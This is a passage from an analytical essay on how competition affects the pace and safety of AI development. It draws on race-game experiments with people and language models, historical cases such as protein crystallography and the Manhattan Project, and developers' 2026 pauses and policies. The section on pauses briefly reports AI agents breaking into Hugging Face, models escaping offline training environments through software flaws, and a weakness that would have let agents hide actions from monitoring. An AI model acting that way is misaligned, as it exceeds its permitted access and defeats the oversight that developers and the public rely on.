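Neither people nor any of these models showed the sudden collapse of unsafe work that the theory predicts between 60 and 90 percent. The two Claude models were more cautious than people on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 worked unsafely 22 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, compared with 56 percent for people.

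Pham and colleagues report that Opus 5 nearly always worked unsafely at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average unsafe rate of a third suggests that it nearly always worked safely at 60 percent risk too. Two partners would do the same if they agreed to choose the better of the first two columns in the table of earnings. But Opus 5 was playing a copy of itself, and copies tend to make the same choice whether or not they are cooperating. A race against an opponent that opens with an unsafe move would be more informative.

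People's play varied far more than any one model's. A clustering program sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people showed all of them, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Players with similar averages can also behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano worked unsafely almost as often as people did, but the opponent's last move had 48 percent of the weight in predicting people's choices and only 7 percent in predicting this model's.

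It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this mainly on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the state after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. When the prompt also stated what each choice would earn and risk in the current round, its unsafe work rose from 52 to 61 percent. The seven models in the main comparison may well understand the game better, but Pham and colleagues don't show this.

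Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in the 180 races with more than two companies. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano worked unsafely 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily as companies were added. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more competitors, because the companies always share a market worth 4 units, so adding one also makes safe work less profitable. If all of them work safely, each earns 0.33 units a round in a race of three, earns nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 in a race of five. Pham and colleagues ran no matching races with two companies.

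In these larger races, whether GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind depended on the prompt. It worked unsafely 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, but when the prompt described the company's head as a bold risk-taker, the rates were 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suggest that companies get into the lead by working unsafely more often. Risk-taking may also have affected who led in the study with people, since nobody assigned the players' positions at random. Giving one player in each pair a head start by lottery would solve this problem.

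Instructions affected the models' behavior more than position did. Across the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, moving from the most cautious of six descriptions to the boldest raised unsafe work by 51 to 98 percentage points. They also wrote two prompts that distinguish cooperative from adversarial racing, but report no results for them. One describes an executive who believes that rival companies do better through mutual restraint, and the other an executive who believes they gain only at each other's expense. Any results would show only how well a model follows a description of an attitude, since the prize would still go to the winner alone.

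### The missing experiment

Someone who speeds up when a rival does may be reacting to the rival or just to being behind, in the laboratory as well as outside it. A person running late for a train also takes more risks the further behind schedule she is. If participants in the July study did take risks because they were behind, they might have done the same against a clock. Testing this would require a condition without a rival.

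A version without the second player has to keep the reward for speed the same. In the July version, steps matter only for finishing ahead of the other company, so a lone player would win the 100 points at any speed.

An experiment could separate the effect of a rival from that of a deadline by showing every participant a marker that moves along the track, repeating an earlier player's moves. Half would be told that the marker is another company, whose owner gets the prize if it finishes ahead of them. The other half would be told that it is a deadline, and that nobody gets the prize if it passes them. The steps, payments and risks would be identical. If participants worked unsafely 56 percent of the time in both groups, the deadline would explain all of their haste. If the rate were 56 percent in the company group but 35 percent in the deadline group, the presence of a rival would account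 for the 21-point difference.

A third group could face another company, with both players receiving the full prize if that company succeeded safely. That would reproduce Kosoy's cooperative race and show whether people let a safer player go ahead, as the firm with the worse test result does in the two-firm example. A recorded opponent can't retaliate, so a fourth group would need live opponents to show how much of the unsafe work comes from players provoking each other.

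There is no known published study with this design. The closest is *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), which imitates competition among scientists. Students at Arizona State University saw a grid of 25 black tiles and had to guess whether more of them were yellow or blue underneath. They could uncover one tile a second. Each correct guess earned 15 cents, and each wrong one cost 15 cents. One group had 20 minutes to complete as many grids as possible. The other played against the recorded times of an earlier participant, and earned nothing on a grid if that person had already guessed it correctly.

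Students with a competitor uncovered fewer tiles before guessing, and their guesses were less accurate. In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could save time by working faster instead of guessing on less evidence. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made students work faster, but they call that result inconclusive.

This is better evidence about rivalry than the July study, because some participants had no rival and were still in a hurry. But the two groups had different reasons to be quick. Suppose a student spends 15 seconds on a grid and earns 0.6 points from it on average. With only the 20-minute limit, spending another second to uncover a tile loses them about 0.04 points. When a competitor is about to guess correctly, that second can lose them the whole point. Students with competitors may have guessed early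 because speed was worth more, and they might have done the same under an equally strict time limit.

There is also some evidence that people take bad risks even without a rival. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, had participants decide when to stop a project that loses value on average. In a contest, continuing can make sense because a lucky run might overtake the others. Participants did keep going, but contrary to the theory, they behaved much the same when their pay didn't depend on a contest. The task doesn't reward speed, so it can't replace the missing experiment, but the result is a reason not to assume that players in the race game would become careful without a rival.

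## Science and engineering done in a hurry, with and without rivals

The race games had no group of players who faced a deadline but no rival. Structural biology comes closer to providing that comparison, because some scientists in the field badly need to be first and others don't.

### Protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which drug designers and other researchers use. A scientist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and adjusts a model until it fits the pattern the X-rays make. Spending more months on the crystal or the model usually makes the result more accurate, but it also gives another team time to publish first.

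Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 proteins in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. They used only the first structure released for each protein and measured four things.

1. Potential is the attention a structure was likely to get. Hill and Stein predicted its citations from facts that scientists knew before they started, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein.
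2. Competition means that a second team had already deposited nearly the same structure when the first team's became public.
3. Speed is the time from the X-ray session to the deposit. It leaves out growing the crystal, which can take longest.
4. Quality combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data that the scientist had set aside, and the number of implausible angles in the molecule. The archive calculates or checks all three, so scientists can't inflate them.

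Among scientists in universities and companies, a structure at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10 percent chance of being in a race, compared with 6 percent for one at the 10th percentile. Scientists also finished the high-potential structures sooner and at lower quality.

Important proteins might simply be harder to model, which would lower their quality without any racing. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, whose publicly funded job is to fill gaps in the catalogue of known shapes. These groups publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they have less to lose if someone publishes first. If important proteins are harder, both kinds of scientist should do worse on them. This is how their results change between low and high potential:

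| | Other scientists | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The last column gives Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. It may be too low, because structural genomics groups probably also compete a little.

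The groups with less to fear from rivals were also much faster, averaging 0.6 years from collecting X-ray data to depositing a structure, compared with 1.7 for other scientists. This is partly because they seldom stop to write a paper and their proteins tend to be smaller and simpler, so the gap doesn't prove that rivalry slows people down. But they do try to release their results as quickly as possible, which makes them a fairly good example of a cooperative race. Their work was about as good as everyone else's on the least important proteins and clearly better on the most important ones.

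One weakness in the evidence is that Hill and Stein's direct comparison found almost no difference in quality between structures that were in a race and structures that weren't (0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance). They suggest, plausibly, that scientists rush because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so actual races are a poor measure of the pressure scientists felt. As a check, they used the fact that human proteins attract more races than those of other species. By this method, a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of a race goes with about two months less work and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. The method works only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality.

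Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a competitor was very unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish, while those told that one was very likely said 11 months. Yet the second group planned only 3.4 percent less checking, on a scale that covered steps such as repeating key experiments. Perhaps they expected to work harder, drop other projects, or do the same checks less thoroughly. The answers are also hypothetical, which makes them weaker evidence than records of what researchers did.

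Other scientists later repaired about three quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement to a structure took an average of 3.1 years. They usually had to grow new crystals and start again, at roughly $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, including many that were no better than the original, so the lower one seems a more believable cost of racing. Neither figure shows whether competition is bad for science overall, since it may also make people work harder or choose better problems.

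These losses occurred even though the prize was far from winner-take-all. Hill and Stein found in their companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), that the loser of such a race still gets some of the credit.

Protein crystallographers once ended races early by custom: if a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let it finish the structure. This resembles OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a value-aligned project that is close to AGI, but the custom was easier to apply because rivals only had to know whether a team had crystals and didn't have to judge its values. The custom died out as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

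A carelessly determined protein structure can mislead the people who use it, but someone can replace it. If a developer launched a misaligned superintelligence, there might be nobody alive to redo the work. Crystallographers and AI developers both decide for themselves when their work is good enough, but readers can look up a structure's quality scores in the archive, and AI developers have no equivalent.

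### COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Eleven months later, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, and one from Moderna a week after that. The fastest vaccine to develop before then, against mumps, had taken about four years. Thousands of people were dying every day, so the companies would have had reason to hurry even without rivals.

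Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development, supported six candidates. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, found that development followed traditional practices with some adaptations. Companies saved time in three main ways.

1. They overlapped the trial phases. A company usually finishes animal studies, tests a few dozen people for side effects, tests a few hundred to choose a dose, and only then starts a large trial. In 2020, companies began some phases before the previous ones had ended.
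2. They started manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked.
3. Governments bought doses in advance, so companies didn't have to wait to see whether there would be a market.

Pfizer and Moderna also had help with their COVID-19 vaccines that no company could have arranged. Researchers had been working on related coronaviruses and on mRNA, the technology in both vaccines, for years. The virus was also spreading fast, which shortened the trials, because a trial has to continue until enough people fall ill. Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants and ended with 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If the virus had spread half as fast, collecting the same evidence would have taken about twice as long.

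The companies still ran large randomized trials, and independent boards watched for harm. The FDA said it expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50 percent of cases, and asked companies to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. When a volunteer in AstraZeneca's trial fell seriously ill in September 2020, the company stopped giving doses. The American part of the trial stayed on hold for nearly seven weeks, while Pfizer and Moderna continued their own trials.

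Haste did cause problems. AstraZeneca mistakenly gave some volunteers half a dose, which made the results harder to trust. Hill and Stein attribute the error to time pressure. Two months is also too short to find every side effect, and no trial is large enough to find the rarest ones. In April 2021, American authorities paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million recipients.

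Public money removed a reason for vaccine companies to wait for trial results before building factories. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has a 40 percent chance of working. If the company builds before the trial ends, it has a 60 percent chance of wasting the money, for an expected loss of $300 million. If the vaccine works, six months of earlier sales are worth $400 million, for an expected gain of $160 million. The company should therefore wait. If the government pays for the factory, the company can build at once and save six months, whether or not it has a competitor.

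The money also made finishing second more valuable. GAO lists production contracts for all six candidates, signed between July and November 2020, so a company could expect to sell its vaccine even if another arrived first. Demand had much the same effect. Two doses for everyone in the world would have come to over 15 billion, and Pfizer hoped to make up to 1.3 billion in 2021. In the Armstrong model's terms, enmity was low. Merck gave up on its own vaccines in January 2021 and agreed in March to help make Johnson & Johnson's, although the government paid it to do so.

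Some rivalry remained in the development of Covid-19 vaccines. Under its first American contract, worth $1.95 billion, Pfizer would be paid only for doses delivered after authorisation. Governments also competed for the first doses, and rich countries got most of them. It's hard to tell how much competition between the companies sped up the work, because they all had the same deadline and most had public money.

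Competition among vaccine companies did little damage because a company couldn't win by cutting precautions, as teams can in the Armstrong model. It couldn't legally sell a vaccine without a trial. In September 2020, nine competing companies publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines worked and were safe. They gave up little by promising this, since the FDA was unlikely to accept anything less.

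Overlapping the phases of testing is much riskier for AI than for vaccines. In the United States, no agency has to approve a frontier AI system before its developer uses it, and developers have no agreed standard for success like the FDA's 50 percent efficacy threshold for COVID-19 vaccines. A vaccine trial limits harm to its volunteers, who can be few at first, and a company that starts its large trial too early can still stop it. But a superintelligence that escaped its developers' control could harm people who had never agreed to the test.

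### The human genome

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, began in 1990 and planned to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In February 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to release new sequences every day, long before publishing papers about them. The commentary *Bermuda 2.0* explains that they did so partly to keep the genome in the public domain. They also had practical reasons. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the practice to biologists studying a nematode worm, who had no rival racing them to finish and shared data daily to coordinate their work and catch errors.

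In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon called Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years and sell access to the data. The public project cut the DNA into large pieces, worked out where each belonged, and then read the pieces one at a time. Celera planned to shred the whole genome at once and have computers fit the fragments together. This was faster but riskier, because about half the genome consists of repeated sequences that a computer can easily misplace.

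The public project changed its schedule within months.

| | Rough draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | None | 2005 |
| Plan of autumn 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| Plan of March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| Result | June 2000 | April 2003 |

It also switched to producing a rough draft of everything before finishing any large part, but kept its map of large pieces.

The timing is good evidence that Celera's entry sped up the draft. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for much of the public work, greatly increased its funding within days of Venter's announcement. But new sequencing machines also arrived around the same time, and both sides bought them from Celera's parent company. Two leaders of the public project, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had already proposed a faster, rougher approach in the mid-1990s. Without Celera, the project would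 probably still have finished before 2005. Competition may deserve most of the credit for the early draft, but less for the finished sequence, which is what many researchers needed.

Both sides arranged for the race to end in a tie. On 26 June 2000, Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American part of the public project, joined President Clinton at the White House to announce that they had read the human genome, though both drafts still had many gaps. Sharing the credit removed much of the reward for being first, and the public project then spent nearly three years filling gaps and correcting errors.

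Repairing a rushed genome took much less work than repairing a rushed protein structure. Hill and Stein point out that haste does little harm when others can add to the early work without repeating it. Their example is a biologist who collected egg proteins from over 700 species of bird. If he had published after 350, someone else could have added the rest. Later work on the genome similarly reused most of the draft.

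The public project had features of both kinds of race. It hurried because of Celera and didn't want Celera to control the genome, but it gave away its results every day, including to Celera, which combined them with its own. Celera shared much less in return. The dispute was over who could use the genome, so the public scientists would presumably have welcomed a competitor that released everything for free, just as Kosoy would welcome anyone else who solved alignment.

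Releasing data daily was also safer for the Human Genome Project than it would be for AI developers. DNA sequences helped Celera's business but were unlikely to help it cause a catastrophe, whereas an alignment method with high spillover might help a careless developer build a dangerous system. An error in the sequence affected only the people who relied on it, so the project could publish a draft without a regulator's approval. The amount of DNA to read was fixed, yet both sides announced success well before they had finished. AI developers would find it even easier to announce success early, because AGI has no agreed definition.

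### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb with British help, began largely because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. Germany had decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, but the Allies didn't learn this for more than two years. In late 1944, before the bomb was finished, captured documents showed that the German work was far behind, so competition with Germany no longer justified the hurry.

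Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, then asked to leave. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he wrote 40 years later, he says he had worked on the bomb to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he had been shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, an obituary by Holdren, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* both describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

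Rotblat's colleagues gave him several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some scientists thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and wanted to postpone any debate until peace came. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide. This is one man's memory of a large laboratory, but the first three reasons are believable because none depends on the threat of a German bomb.

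Rotblat's departure couldn't easily have persuaded colleagues who might have left if others did, because security officers forbade him to tell them why he was leaving. The officers had compiled a file that accused him of planning to give secrets to the Soviets, and they imposed the ban even though he easily disproved the accusation. The official reason for his departure was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

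Work on the atomic bomb didn't slow down when Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed things up than in the months between the surrender and the use of the bomb. The new deadlines were President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam in July and the American invasion of Japan planned for November. The laboratory tested the first bomb on 16 July, the day before the Potsdam conference opened.

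Rotblat had been racing Germany by the test of the single-developer pace, because he stopped when Germany did. The project as a whole is harder to judge. Germany may have been the reason to start, but by 1945 the reasons for haste included ending the war, a possible Soviet rival, and the curiosity of thousands of people who wanted to see whether the bomb worked. New reasons for haste can replace the original one before anyone in an organisation decides whether it still needs to hurry.

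The postwar years are a better test. Japan had surrendered and no other country had the bomb. Many scientists returned to universities, and work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb went slowly. Then the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and five months later Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb programme to go ahead. So haste faded when the war was over and no rival had a bomb, and it returned when a rival got one. The American atomic bomb project, which began with a mistaken belief about Germany's progress, had helped to create that rival, since Stalin made the Soviet bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima.

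The Manhattan Project resembles AI development more than the other cases do, because no outside regulator could stop the final step. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but Hans Bethe's calculations indicated that it wouldn't. Physicists could check this because they understood the relevant reactions fairly well, whereas nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

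The bomb project also had a clear end point. Everyone at the test site could see that the bomb had worked, and anyone who had stayed only out of curiosity could then leave. An AI developer may have no such moment, because each model is a step toward a better one, and a system that seems aligned in every test could still fail later.

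## What developers did in 2026

No single test marks the end of AI development, so each developer has to decide for itself when to slow down. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for a while, and Anthropic also wrote down when it would stop and when it wouldn't. These decisions are better evidence of how much rivals affect the companies' pace than a remark at a conference.

### A promise that depends on the lead

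In September 2023 Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy that way. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in practice this meant the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

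In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with narrower ones. An appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company will do about competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe |
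| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is highly capable in this sense if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. The promise in the first row lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

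The table doesn't cover the case where a careless competitor is close behind, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. It says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

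A company with no competitors is always in the lead, so under this policy it would have to hold back a highly capable model until it could show that it had contained the danger, however long that took. It wouldn't have to if a careless rival were close behind. Anthropic has therefore stated in writing that competition can make it go faster than it would alone, at least for its most powerful models. The policy is stronger evidence than Amodei's answer at the World Economic Forum because it binds the staff who apply it, though only until the board changes it, as the board had just done.

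The policy is less clear about whether the race is cooperative. Anthropic says it worries about what careless developers would do, which is also why Kosoy is in a hurry. It promises that if every competitor were careful, it would match their precautions instead of exploiting the delay, and a company that only wanted to win would be unlikely to promise that. However, Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about its competitors is clear or strong, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know. A company that overestimates its rivals' carelessness would seldom have to stop. OpenAI's promise to assist a careful competitor has the same weakness.

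*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the revision, defends it by arguing that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for people thinking it had bound itself. This defence is fair, but it means rivals' behaviour could have ended the earlier promise too. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors when it revised the policy again in July.

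### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI paused training because, in July 2026, a swarm of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said that for two weeks it stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

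OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then built offline environments for training and testing, and set its strongest models to break out of them. The models succeeded at first. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

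These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for days or weeks while its rivals continue and remain a leading developer, so some of its pace is a choice. But OpenAI would probably have stopped even with no rivals, because agents that break into other companies are a legal and commercial danger to their owner. We can learn little about competition from a pause after an accident unless we know how long the developer would have waited without rivals.

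On 22 October METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described weaknesses found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A company without a rival a few months behind could have kept training on hold until the fixes were verified. This only hints that competition influenced the decision to resume, since these weaknesses may have had nothing to do with the September escape.

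OpenAI also faced outside pressure. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi reprints a letter that Senator Bernie Sanders sent to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August. Sanders quoted each company's earlier promise to stop if it couldn't control its models, told them to keep it, and warned that the Senate would act if they didn't. A pause under such a threat doesn't show what a company would do without one.

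Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, went further than Sanders. He thought the situation had become so dangerous that a developer should stop capabilities research whatever its rivals did, and that doing so would make it easier for others to stop. His view implies, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, that the hazard has passed the upper cutoff, above which a leader slows down even if its rival doesn't. Thezvi wasn't convinced, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier. The developers evidently disagreed with Irving, since none stopped for good.

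### Six weeks without an accident

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wanted time to protect the company's model weights from theft and to improve alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay.

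Anthropic continued small-scale research while it delayed pretraining its next AI model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and planned to move more than 100 others. Anthropic would delay pretraining further if the improvements weren't good enough by January. Amodei said the time had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

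Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart." If the gap is three months, six weeks uses up nearly half of it, whereas OpenAI's 11 days used about an eighth. His comparison with the gap between developers suggests how much rivals matter to him, since a developer without competitors would judge a delay by how much safety work it allowed.

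Anthropic's six-week delay is about 4 percent of the slowdown in Gan's model, where removing the contest for first place adds 37 months to development. Gan's exact figures are not reliable, but even if they were several times too high, the delay would have offset only a small part of the speed that competition adds.

The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying pretraining. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. New versions of two models came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. In October, the prospectus for the share sale had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors.

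The prospectus supports Anthropic's case. A company has no reason to exaggerate such a delay to people it wants to buy its shares, and, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. So the delay was probably real, and the company regarded it as a disadvantage. We still can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the original date.

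Anthropic had given up some of its lead before. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June, and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." This is roughly what Carlsmith calls burning a lead. But a developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so holding back a release may cost money without slowing the race much.

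Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, it may still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment, and in the same essay he recommends a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

If each generation of models needs help from the one before, a compulsory wait limits the number of generations per year. A 14-day wait allows at most 26, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. The rule has little effect while a new generation takes months to develop, but it begins to matter when AI can produce its own successor in days, a process called recursive self-improvement.

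In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a wait of 14 days per generation hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations follow once self-improvement takes off, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waits would total 84 days, compared with a year or a year and a half under the proposed law.

Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days if everyone has to wait, but accepts 14 days if only Anthropic does. This difference is perhaps the clearest figure from 2026 for how much competition shortens one developer's precautions. The measure is imprecise because he also says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and some of the difference may be ordinary caution about an untried rule.

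### Three proposals for slowing down together

If developers would wait longer when others also have to, they need a way to arrange for everyone to wait. Three proposals from 2026 would let AI progress continue while reducing the reward for getting ahead of other developers.

| Proposal | What happens to the pace | Why getting ahead would pay less | What outsiders would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
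| The July letter | Nothing yet, but governments prepare to slow AI later | A later slowdown would apply to rivals too | Compliance, with tools that people still have to develop |
| Plan A | Superintelligence arrives around 2040 | Companies disclose nearly everything under an international deal | Secret projects and undisclosed research |
| Amodei's September plan | Progress continues, but more slowly | Companies in democracies accept common limits | Training and safety practices inside each company |

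The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asks for the least. As Fudenberg and Koh summarise it, the signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, including employees of frontier developers. They weren't calling for a pause. Dean Ball, a signatory whom thezvi quotes, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate." He and others feared that automated research would make progress many times faster, and wanted to be able to prevent that.

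Some who signed would have gone further. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, though he called his figures very rough. With more time, he would like to see much better interpretability research, regular outside audits and a large effort to automate alignment work. Someone with his estimate would presumably want to go slowly even without competitors.

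The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published its Plan A the same month. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan recommends a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly toward superintelligence. Companies would be open about "everything but the model weights," according to Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. A company would then gain little from a discovery because its competitors would learn it too, which would slow them all down if Gan's model is right.

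Openness on that scale is safe only if the slowdown holds. A country that left the deal could take its competitors' methods with it and go faster than it could have alone. Kokotajlo also wants outsiders to use the openness to check companies' safety work, which resembles Dai's case for public scrutiny.

Thezvi reviews several further suggestions from the AI Futures Project for American developers. One would require every company to devote a minimum share of its computing power to alignment and safety. If the minimum were 30 percent, a company that now devotes 10 percent would lose some speed, but no rival could overtake it by devoting less. The FDA's insistence on vaccine trials similarly kept companies from winning by skipping them. The difficulty is deciding what counts as safety work. Thezvi prefers another suggestion, which would require developers to make a case for a system's safety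 before going ahead, although it would be harder to put into practice.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

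He says he didn't support a slowdown in 2023 because he thinks researchers would have learned little from the extra time. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and what goes wrong. Bostrom's advice to go fast at first and pause near the end rests on the same idea. The argument is respectable, but a developer can use it to postpone slowing down for as long as it expects the next model to be more instructive than the present one.

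### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes a common pace harder to sustain. A model can also be dangerous before its developer deploys it. The July attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally, and Heath describes an unreleased model escaping. Checking only the models companies sell would miss this danger.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk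 staff. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and some details of model design.

METR published findings about Anthropic on 5 November. Tech Trenches reports that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up. Most of this came from AI helping researchers, not from AI working alone. The February policy also uses a doubling of pace as its test for a highly capable model. The two measures differ, but the situations described in that policy no longer look remote.

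Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because even a company with nothing shameful to hide has intellectual property to protect. This is the same problem as a leader refusing to show its work to a follower it distrusts. An evaluator can reduce the problem by sharing a conclusion without the method behind it, if competitors trust the evaluator.

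The 14-day wait would be harder to check than a training date. An evaluator can see which projects used the new model, but has to decide which of them were capabilities research. An honest evaluator might approve an alignment project with high spillover that then makes the next model much stronger. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself currently decides what counts as capabilities research, and that Amodei doesn't say who will check the wait.

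### Replies from rivals and from Washington

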